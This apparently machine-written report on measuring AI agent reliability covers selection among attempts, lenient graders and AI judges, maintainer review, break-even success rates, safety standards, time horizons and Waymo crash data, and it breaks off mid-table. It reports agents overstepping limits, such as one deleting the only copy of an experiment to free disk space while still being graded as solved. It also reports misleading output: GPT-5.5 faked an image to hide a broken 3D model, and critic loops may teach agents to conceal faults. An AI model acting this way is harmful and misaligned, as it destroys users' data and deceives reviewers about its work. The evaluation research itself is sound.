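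The system intervened at 3.4% of steps, or between one and two steps per attempt. The success rate rose from 75.5% to 77.2% for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 72.6% to 74.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not used in the training. MiniMax-M2.7's baseline varied by about 1.4 points between runs, so neither gain is conclusive alone, but the gains are more credible because they were nearly the same for both agents.

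Intervening more often made results worse. On a subset of 202 tasks, the agent solved 72.3% when one version of the small model checked about one step in 200, 67.2% when it checked every step, and 68.5% with no checks. Frequent checks may have hurt because the training examples contrasted very different actions, whereas a single agent's proposals often differ only slightly.

Kwok and colleagues got better results from judging every step. With nine proposed actions per step instead of one, success rose from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench and from 48.7% to 55.7% on τ-bench. Their agents started with a much lower success rate than Zou and colleagues' agents, so they may have had more bad steps to avoid.

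### What selection costs

Selecting among k finished attempts costs k times as much as a single attempt, plus the cost of judging. The results from Zou and colleagues let us calculate what each additional solved task cost, as a multiple of the price of one ordinary attempt.

| Agent | Selection among | Total cost per task | Extra tasks solved out of 500 | Extra cost per extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
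| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 finished attempts | 3.50 | 1.9 | about 660 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Actions at a few steps | 1.09 | 8.7 | about 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 finished attempts | 4.19 | 8.5 | about 190 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Actions at a few steps | 1.13 | 8.4 | about 8 |

The 660 figure is very uncertain because it is based on a gain close to zero. The step-level costs also leave out the small model, which Zou and colleagues assume is free to run. Still, the differences are large enough that choosing at a few steps looks more efficient for these agents. A company that badly needs the extra successes could combine the two methods, though the combined gain might be smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

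Most of the benefit in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' system came from the first round of judging. With one comparator vote per pair, the system solved 75.5% of tasks at $0.97 per task, including the cost of the eight attempts. Three votes per pair raised this to 76.2% at $1.10 per task, or about $19 for each extra task solved.

A buyer can also compare these prices with the cost of a better agent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% with single attempts at a reported $1.05 per task. The comparison is loose because the providers' settings and discounts differ, but it suggests that eight attempts by a small model plus a judge cost about as much as one attempt by a larger model and worked about as well. Selection increases running time less than it increases cost, because the attempts and many of the judgments can run in parallel.

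### Failures that remain after selection

Selection raises the success rate but doesn't show which submitted outputs are wrong. A selector that only ranks attempts always picks one, even on tasks like the 105 where every patch was bad. At a 76.4% success rate, 118 of 500 submitted patches are still bad.

A judge that could flag failed attempts would help, but current models do this poorly on long programming attempts. Rahman and colleagues had several leading models judge 600 such attempts, of which 306 had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the failures. If a user accepted every attempt it didn't flag, 54% of the accepted attempts would be correct, barely more than the 49% in the whole set. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failures, which would raise the share to 71%, but it would also reject more than half of the correct attempts.

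The last step of a failed attempt usually doesn't reveal the failure either. In Rahman and colleagues' study of programming and computer use, about 84% of failed attempts ended on a step that looked correct.

An attempt can pass the final check and still do harm. In one example from the study, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The grader counted the task as solved. Depending on which model reviewed the records, between 3 and 14 of the solved attempts included an irreversible, destructive action. That is a small share of the study's 2,518 attempts, but pass and fail labels alone don't train a selector to avoid them.

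A selected score also doesn't show how often the whole system would repeat a success, and an agent with a selector can be as erratic as an agent alone. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving a task, and a selector picks a correct attempt 90% of the time when there is one. With eight attempts, the system succeeds about 90% of the time. If eight customers bring the same task, the chance that all eight get a correct result is only 43%, assuming the selector's errors are independent. If the selector instead makes the same mistake on the same task every time, some tasks will always succeed and others will always fail.

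Studies of selectors rarely report pass^k for the complete system, so it is usually unclear which of these patterns a buyer would get. One likely reason is that measuring pass^8 for a system that chooses among eight attempts takes at least 64 attempts per task, plus the judging.

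## Checking accepted work again with stricter tests and expert reviewers

The success rates in the previous sections depend on what a grader accepted, and graders accept some wrong work. To find out how much, researchers recheck outputs that passed an automated check, using a stricter standard such as a larger set of tests or an expert's opinion. Some studies also examine rejected outputs, because the automated check can be too strict.

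### Short programs and extended tests

In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues rechecked accepted solutions to HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier and counted a solution as correct only if it also passed the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Most models made 200 attempts at each HumanEval task and 50 at each MBPP task. Command Light, a weak model from Cohere, made 1,000 attempts at each HumanEval task because it often produced no passing solution.

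One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also cut off the decimals, turning 2.5 into 2, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Incorrect solutions that passed the original tests also tended to be less readable than correct ones.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that were wrong. By the ceiling formula, this would happen even if the verifier missed the same share of every model's mistakes, because weaker models make more of them. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that weak models' mistakes are harder to catch.

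To find the best k, Stroebl and colleagues shuffled each model's 200 attempts 1,000 times, each time submitting the first attempt that passed the original tests. A correct submission earned one point, and a wrong submission lost between zero and eight points. With a four-point penalty, the best k was five or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With small penalties, the best k was much higher for some model families than for others, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

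The extended tests had faults too. On 28 MBPP+ tasks, they failed every solution that had passed the original tests, mainly because the grader couldn't handle very large numbers. Stroebl and colleagues removed those tasks. Some of the remaining tasks are ambiguous. For example, one solution counted as wrong because it reported an error when given an empty list, instead of returning an empty list.

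### Stronger tests for recent agents

These models are long out of date, but *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. Its system wrote tests for code that the existing tests didn't reach. It also generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks, and the new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

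Earlier estimates were lower. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes a study that ran all the available tests on patches from three systems and found that 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites an estimate that agents could pass 5.3% of the tasks without fixing the problem, which inflated their scores by 2.3%. Yu and colleagues probably found more errors because they designed tests to catch wrong patches. However, a generated test can require behavior that the bug report didn't specify, so some of the rejected patches may have been correct.

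A leaderboard entry contains one patch per task, so these results can't provide an updated best k, but they show that false acceptance remains a problem with much stronger agents.

### Project maintainers as reviewers

Tests check how code behaves, but the maintainers who decide which changes to merge into a project also care whether other people can read and extend the code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches and say whether they would merge them. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The patches came from five models and covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

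METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. It asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This favored the agents, since maintainers normally expect a patch to include tests.

Maintainers don't always agree on what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, the model would score 50%. All the human patches pass the benchmark's tests, so the test scores needed no adjustment.

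On average, the maintainer scores were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores with the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 patches. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% baseline is about 54% to 80%, so the gap could be anywhere from 15 to 29 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would inflate the baseline and make the AI patches look worse than they were. But some of the gap is almost certainly real, because it would disappear only if the true baseline were about 39%.

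The maintainers rejected some patches for not fixing the problem or for breaking other code, which makes them clear false acceptances by the tests. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as verbosity or disregard for the project's conventions. Whether accepting these patches counts as an error depends on the user, because messy code matters much less in a script that someone will run once than in a library that volunteers will maintain for years.

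The reasons also differed between models. Claude Opus 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly because many patches that would have failed the tests now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. Maintainer scores rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, maintainer scores rose faster than test scores.

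METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it, but the agents had no chance to. METR also expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so today's agents may do considerably better.

Maintainers' standards are still hard for newer models to meet, at least on harder tasks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers write tasks and define what they would merge. A patch scores zero if it has a fault that would stop a maintainer from merging it, and otherwise earns points on a weighted list of criteria. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for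 GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 49.1% for the model of the same name. Patches without such a fault can still lose points, so the share of acceptable patches is probably higher than these scores. The tasks are too different from METR's to show whether the gap has narrowed.

### Tests that reject valid work

METR found few cases of the opposite error, where tests reject a valid patch. It had maintainers review failed patches for 27 tasks, and this error had occurred on only one. But METR didn't choose the tasks at random, and a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

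OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a much bigger problem in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The audit estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, which it had made in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) after criticising SWE-bench Verified for flawed tests and for leaks into models' training data.

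An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated them by running tests and reading the projects' code, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so both may have missed some faults.

The engineers chose overly lenient tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Most of the other faults can make valid work fail. For example, a test might call a new function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a working patch that uses a different name fails. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of SWE-bench Lite in which 10% of the 300 tasks left out necessary information, such as names or exact wording. SWE-Bench Pro adds requirements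 and interface descriptions to its tasks to avoid this, but evidently these additions weren't enough.

Tests like these can also exaggerate the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose every patch an agent writes is valid, but only one in ten happens to use the name the test expects. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is 65%, even though the tenth patch is no better than the first.

The pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed the expected detail from the surrounding code or remembered it from training.

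### Freelance projects judged by people

There is usually no test to run on a video or a floor plan, so Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, had people judge all the work. They collected 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. For each project, three evaluators compared the agent's files with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's files as the commissioned work.

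In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Across all agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. In one case, an agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems. When nearly all the work is bad, evaluators who reject nearly everything will usually agree by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable that the evaluators had marked as successful, which is more reassuring.

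Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The rise is due partly to better models and partly to how the agents were set up. For the July results, agents had more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each deliverable, and the first revised it until the second accepted it or the budget ran out.

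Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that agents could replace freelancers, because the index leaves out projects that involve working with a client or a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

### Judges that overrate stronger agents

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge on four older agents until the judge's overall acceptance rate roughly matched the human rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the judge accepted far too many deliverables. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

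In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was a shapeless mass. A reviewer has to open the 3D file to catch this, and current agents still struggle with professional software. The critic may have made this worse, because an agent that revises its work until one AI system accepts it may learn to hide the faults that another AI system would miss.

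*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming. Three models judged patches by 35 agents for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For the median agent, the two more lenient judges accepted about 66% of failed patches, and the strictest accepted 40%. On the same task, the judges were more likely to accept a failed patch if it came from a stronger agent.

Stronger agents may make subtler mistakes. They may also write more valid patches that the tests wrongly reject, since "failed" here means that a patch failed the benchmark's tests. The Remote Labor Index results don't have this problem, because people judged the work.

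This is consistent with what Stroebl and colleagues found. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes, so a larger share of its accepted work can be correct even if the judge misses a larger share of those mistakes.

### Separating the checker from the agent

The share of accepted work that is good depends on the agent as well as the checker, so the false-acceptance rate, the share of bad work that the checker accepts, is a better measure of the checker. For the top agent in *SWE-ABS*, the original tests accepted 78.8% of patches, but only 62.2% also passed the stronger tests. Of every 100 patches, 37.8 were therefore bad, and the original tests accepted 16.6 of those, a false-acceptance rate of 44%. The table shows the same calculation for the other studies. The calculation assumes that the original check never rejected good work. If it did, the false-acceptance rates would be higher.

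| Original check | Stricter standard | Agent | Accepted by original check | Good by stricter standard | Share of accepted work that is good | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench tests | Tests added by Yu and colleagues | Top-ranked agent | 78.8% | 62.2% | 79% | 44% |
| SWE-bench tests | Maintainers paid by METR, adjusted | Average of five models | 58% | 33% | 58% | 36% |
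| AI judge | Human evaluators | Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8% | 8.3% | 44% | 11% |
| AI judge | Human evaluators | GPT-5.5 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 35% | 12% |

The AI judge has the lowest false-acceptance rates, but its approvals are the least likely to be correct because the agents it judged rarely succeeded. If its false-acceptance rate stayed at 12% for an agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time, as Claude Fable 5.2 does, about 85% of the work the judge accepted would be good. But the false-acceptance rate might well rise for a stronger agent, so anyone using such a judge should recheck it against human decisions whenever the agent changes.

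A failed re-check shows only that the agent's submitted work wasn't good enough. The agent might have fixed the problem if someone had pointed it out, and the Center for AI Safety found that adding a critic improved the deliverables. METR suggests measuring how long agents and people each take to produce a finished patch when both can respond to reviews.

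## Standards and statistics: the reliability that different deployments require

Whether an agent is reliable enough to act without review depends on what its failures cost. Let B be the benefit of a success and L the loss from a failure, both compared with not using the agent. If the agent succeeds with probability p, an attempt is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when

p > L / (B + L).

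The break-even success rate is 50% when a failure loses as much as a success gains, and 99% when it loses 99 times as much. By the same formula, an agent with success rate p at least breaks even if a failure loses no more than p/(1 − p) times what a success gains. The amounts in the table are illustrative, and a company would have to estimate its own.

| Work | Benefit of a success | Loss from a failure | Break-even success rate |
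|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter | €10 of writing time | €1 of time reading a useless draft | 9% |
| Suggesting code to a programmer | €50 of programming time | €25 of time trying a bad suggestion | 33% |
| Issuing a refund | €4 of staff time | €76 in wrong payments and complaints | 95% |
| Changing a production database | €50 of engineering time | €500,000 of lost data | 99.99% |
| Driving one mile | €1 | €200,000 for a crash | 99.9995% |

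The first two thresholds are low because a person sees the output before it takes effect. If the programmer overlooks a bug that later costs €950, the threshold for the coding assistant rises from 33% to 95%.

Current agents can fall well short of the refund threshold. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1 in Li and colleagues' tests of office tasks, at 66.5%, so it would break even only if a failure cost less than about twice the benefit of a success. Agents' success rates also vary a lot within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), measured how agents perform in the company's own research. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The agents would break even on the checks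 if a failure cost 3.8 times the benefit of a success. For the coding tasks, the limit is a third of the benefit.

The 95% threshold for refunds is calculated as if the staff who would otherwise do the work never make mistakes. If they get 2% of refunds wrong, and their mistakes cost as much as the agent's, the threshold falls to 93%.

### Reversibility, detection and volume

A company can lower the break-even success rate by making failures cheaper. Suppose that restoring the database from a backup costs €450 if someone notices the bad change in time. If someone always does, the break-even rate falls from 99.99% to 90%. If one bad change in 100 goes unnoticed, the average loss per failure is about €5,400 and the break-even rate is 99.1%. Detection matters as much as the backup, but it is hard to automate, since 85% of the failures that Li and colleagues examined ended with the agent closing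 the conversation normally.

Volume doesn't change the threshold as long as each failure costs the same. A refund agent with a 96% success rate earns €0.80 per refund on average, whether it handles ten a day or 10,000. But at 10,000 a day it makes 400 mistakes. If the staff can correct only 100 of them, the rest turn into longer disputes and the average loss per mistake rises. The agent would need a success rate of at least 99% to stay within the staff's capacity.

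An average can be a poor guide to rare, very expensive failures, even when it is correct. An agent that makes 100 database changes a day and succeeds on 99.99% of them breaks even on the figures in the table, but it has a 97% chance of losing the data at least once in a year. A company that couldn't survive one such loss might want to keep the yearly chance below 1%, which requires a failure rate below about one in 3.6 million changes.

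Severity therefore needs its own measure. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, then subtracting the result from 1. They weight low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. These weights treat the worst violation as only four times as bad as the mildest, but a deleted database could easily cost a thousand times as much as a badly formatted record. Buyers should look at the probability and severity of violations separately, and replace the weights with real costs where possible.

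### Numerical targets in safety engineering

Engineers in other fields have long set limits on how often dangerous failures may happen. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A level applies to one safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The form of the limit depends on whether the function has to act more than once a year.

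| Level | Rarely needed: dangerous failures per demand | Often or always needed: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^−2 to 10^−1 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^−3 to 10^−2 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^−4 to 10^−3 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^−5 to 10^−4 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |

Rabanser and colleagues give the requirement for SIL 4 as a failure probability below 10^−5, but that is the lower edge of its band. A function qualifies for SIL 4 if it fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000.

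Engineers choose the level by working back from how often they can tolerate the harm. If the pressure in a tank gets too high once in ten years, and the operator will tolerate a burst tank once in 5,000 years, the valve may fail on no more than one demand in 500, which is SIL 2. The same valve on a tank of poisonous gas near a town would need a higher level because a burst would do more harm, even if the pressure rose no more often.

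Aviation also ties the permitted frequency of failures to their severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target for catastrophic failures, which Rabanser and colleagues also cite, is no more than one per billion flight hours. The target for hazardous failures, the next category down, is one per ten million. The catastrophic target is based on accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate equally among them.

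Copying any of these numbers into a specification for an agent would be a mistake, because they cover only dangerous failures, while pass@1 counts a deleted database and a missing note in a customer's file equally. An agent with a 5% failure rate could be safe enough if all its failures were as minor as the missing note.

The numbers also mostly describe hardware, which fails at random. Two independent valves that each fail on one demand in 100 will both fail on only one in 10,000. Agents' mistakes are more like design faults, which repeat in every copy. Kohli's panel of nine AI judges, for example, was equivalent to only about two independent judges. Both fields handle faults in ordinary software mainly through rules for how to develop and check it, because nobody has a good way to put a probability on an undiscovered bug. A valve also has one job under known conditions, whereas an agent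 gets open-ended requests and its provider may replace the underlying model.

The targets are better suited to a simple guard around the agent, such as a rule in the payment system that rejects any refund larger than the original order. If the agent attempts an excessive refund once in 1,000 requests and the guard fails to block one in 1,000 of those attempts, a customer receives too much about once in a million requests. A company can specify and test such a guard completely. But it would not stop a refund to the wrong customer if the amount was within the limit.

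### Explicit thresholds for AI agents

Most agent benchmarks rank models without stating what score would be good enough for unsupervised use. One exception is a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compares six models with an "employee standard" on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. An employee is a sensible comparison because an employee is often the alternative to an agent, but this standard reflects what one research organisation expects of its staff. Another employer's standard could be much lower or higher.

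The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying a percentage. This is reasonable because the break-even rate varies so much between uses, but each provider must therefore justify its own figure.

### Time horizons at higher success rates

Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so a company could try to meet its threshold by assigning only short ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives estimates of how short they would have to be. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it, regardless of how long the agent takes. For each model, it fits a curve to the results of several attempts at each of about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity:

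p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the task's length, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the longest task on which the model would reach a required success rate p:

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. A lower β spreads them further apart. The table has METR's estimates of the 50% and 80% horizons for four models from early 2026. The last two columns follow from the formula.

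| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | β | Extrapolated 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.84 | at most 4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.60 | 19 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 1.02 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 0.75 | 45 seconds |

Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so the better choice depends on how much reliability the user needs. Newer models can probably handle longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's autumn update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

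The 99% column deserves very little trust. METR tested how the curve would change if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The curve became steeper because it no longer had to fit a few failures on easy tasks. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. From these new values, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes instead of 19 seconds.

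METR also tried a version of the curve in which a model's success rate never exceeds 99.5%, however short the task. With β = 1 and the same h, this cap shortens the 80% horizon by less than 3% but halves the 99% horizon, and a 99.9% horizon no longer exists. METR based the cap on research in which people failed trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a further problem by letting the data determine how a task's length relates to its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes. If a half-hour job is cut into five-minute pieces, each piece may therefore be almost as likely to fail as the whole job. Several of the extrapolated 99% horizons are in or just below this range, where METR's curve rests on the assumption that shorter tasks are considerably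 easier.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons. That seems plausible, but a company deciding what to delegate today needs to know the current horizon as well as its growth rate.

Even a well-measured horizon is an average over tasks. Under an earlier version of the test, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user could rely on GPT-5 for the tasks it always completed, but without knowing which ones those were, they would do no better than the average.

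The 50% horizons are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The data are weakest for the longest tasks, because METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change their doubling rate by less than 10%.

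### Human baselines and real work

The people who attempted METR's tasks failed many of them too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits the same kind of curve to their results and estimates that they succeed on only 22% of 16-hour tasks. By that measure, GPT-5 already had longer time horizons than the human participants at both 50% and 80% success, and did worse than they did only on tasks longer than about 4.5 hours.

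METR gives these human failures little weight because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. An employee who knows the project and has a week to deliver would probably do much better. Still, an agent with a 50% success rate on day-long tasks may not be far behind a newly hired contractor, and a 99% requirement might rule out both. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed human attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the current task lengths are based only on people who finished.

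Agents' time horizons appear to be much shorter in real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tests for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while a researcher's request may depend on earlier conversations or turn out to be impossible. The comparison is inexact because Naam had to convert scores on a general capability index into METR horizons, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to the conversion alone. A company should therefore be wary of using benchmark horizons to decide which jobs an agent can do unattended.

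### How many attempts a test needs

Companies can instead test an agent on their own work. If the agent fails with probability q, the probability that it completes n independent attempts without a failure is (1 − q)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below q, this probability must be at most 5%, which requires about 3/q attempts, all successful.

| Success rate to show | Attempts needed with no failures | Attempts needed with one failure |
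|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Twenty successes in twenty attempts, the strictest result in Li and colleagues' experiment, show only that the success rate on that task is above 86%. Testing the aviation target directly would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft, so manufacturers have to rely on analysing the design and testing its parts.

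A good agent can easily fail such a test. One that succeeds on 99.99% of attempts fails a tenth as often as the 99.9% requirement allows, but it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 attempts. If it does fail, the company has to continue to 4,742 attempts. The company should decide before testing starts how many failures it will allow, because almost any agent will eventually pass if the test restarts after every failure.

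Running 3,000 attempts at about a dollar each is affordable, but finding 3,000 different tasks that resemble the agent's future work is harder. Repeating 150 tasks 20 times each is not a substitute for that variety.

The grader has to be more accurate than the agent. If it wrongly rejects one good output in 1,000, a perfect agent has a 95% chance of an apparent failure during the test. A lenient grader misses real failures. *SWE-ABS* rechecked the top agent's patches and found that the original SWE-bench tests had accepted about 44% of the bad ones. With a grader that lenient, it would take about 5,350 attempts without a detected failure to show a success rate of 99.9%.

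### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is one of the few operators of an autonomous system with enough data to support a claim about rare failures. Up to June 2026, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver in Atlanta, Austin, Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. According to company figures quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 crashes.

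These numbers imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers. Chance would typically move a count of 185 by up to about 27 in either direction, so if the human benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 79% and 85%. No agent benchmark measures rare failures nearly that precisely.

The main uncertainty is the human-driver benchmark. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) points out that about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police, while operators of driverless cars must report even minor ones. Carscoops concludes that the cars are probably even safer than the figures suggest, but that would follow only if Waymo hadn't already corrected the benchmark for unreported crashes. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's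 cars crashed less often, at 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

The evidence on deaths is necessarily weaker. About 100 people a day die on US roads, and Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, or about 90 million miles per death. To show a lower rate with 95% confidence, Waymo would need about 270 million miles without a death, which is almost all the miles in its record. With one death, it would need about 430 million. Waymo's reported 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries is encouraging, but it doesn't directly measure deaths.

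Even a record this long covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. If the software misread a rare kind of freeway construction closure, every car that came to one could make the same mistake, and millions of safe miles on other roads would have given little warning.

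## Cost models of human review

Few agents have a record like Waymo's, and many don't reach the success rate they would need to act alone. A person can review their output before it takes effect, but this saves time only if reviewing is much quicker than doing the work. Let H be the time a person needs to do the task, R the time to review one attempt, and p the agent's success rate. If the person reviews one attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt is wrong, the average time is

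R + (1 − p)H.

This is less than H when p > R/H. The agent's own cost comes on top, but it is usually small compared with wages.

With H = 100 minutes and R = 20, the break-even success rate is 20%. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time cuts the person's average time to 60 minutes, and one that succeeds 90% of the time cuts it to 30. At 10%, the person spends 110 minutes on average and would finish sooner without the agent. If the review took 50 minutes, the break-even rate would be 50%.

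The formula can overestimate the time per task, because a person can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again. If repairs take 40 minutes on average, each task takes only 60 minutes even if the agent never fully succeeds.

### Several attempts, reviewed in turn

The person can also ask for another attempt after rejecting one. With up to k attempts, and the same chance of success each time, the average time is

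R × (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p + (1 − p)^k × H.

The first term is the time spent on reviews, and the second is the time spent on tasks that no attempt solved. A person checks the attempts instead of the oracle used in pass@k, and each review takes time R. If three attempts at the 100-minute task fail, the total is 160 minutes.

The table uses agents A and B from the first section. A always solves the same 60% of tasks, while B has a 60% chance of solving each task. Agent C also averages 60%, with an 85% chance on two thirds of tasks and 10% on the rest.

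| Attempts allowed | A: average minutes | B: average minutes | C: average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
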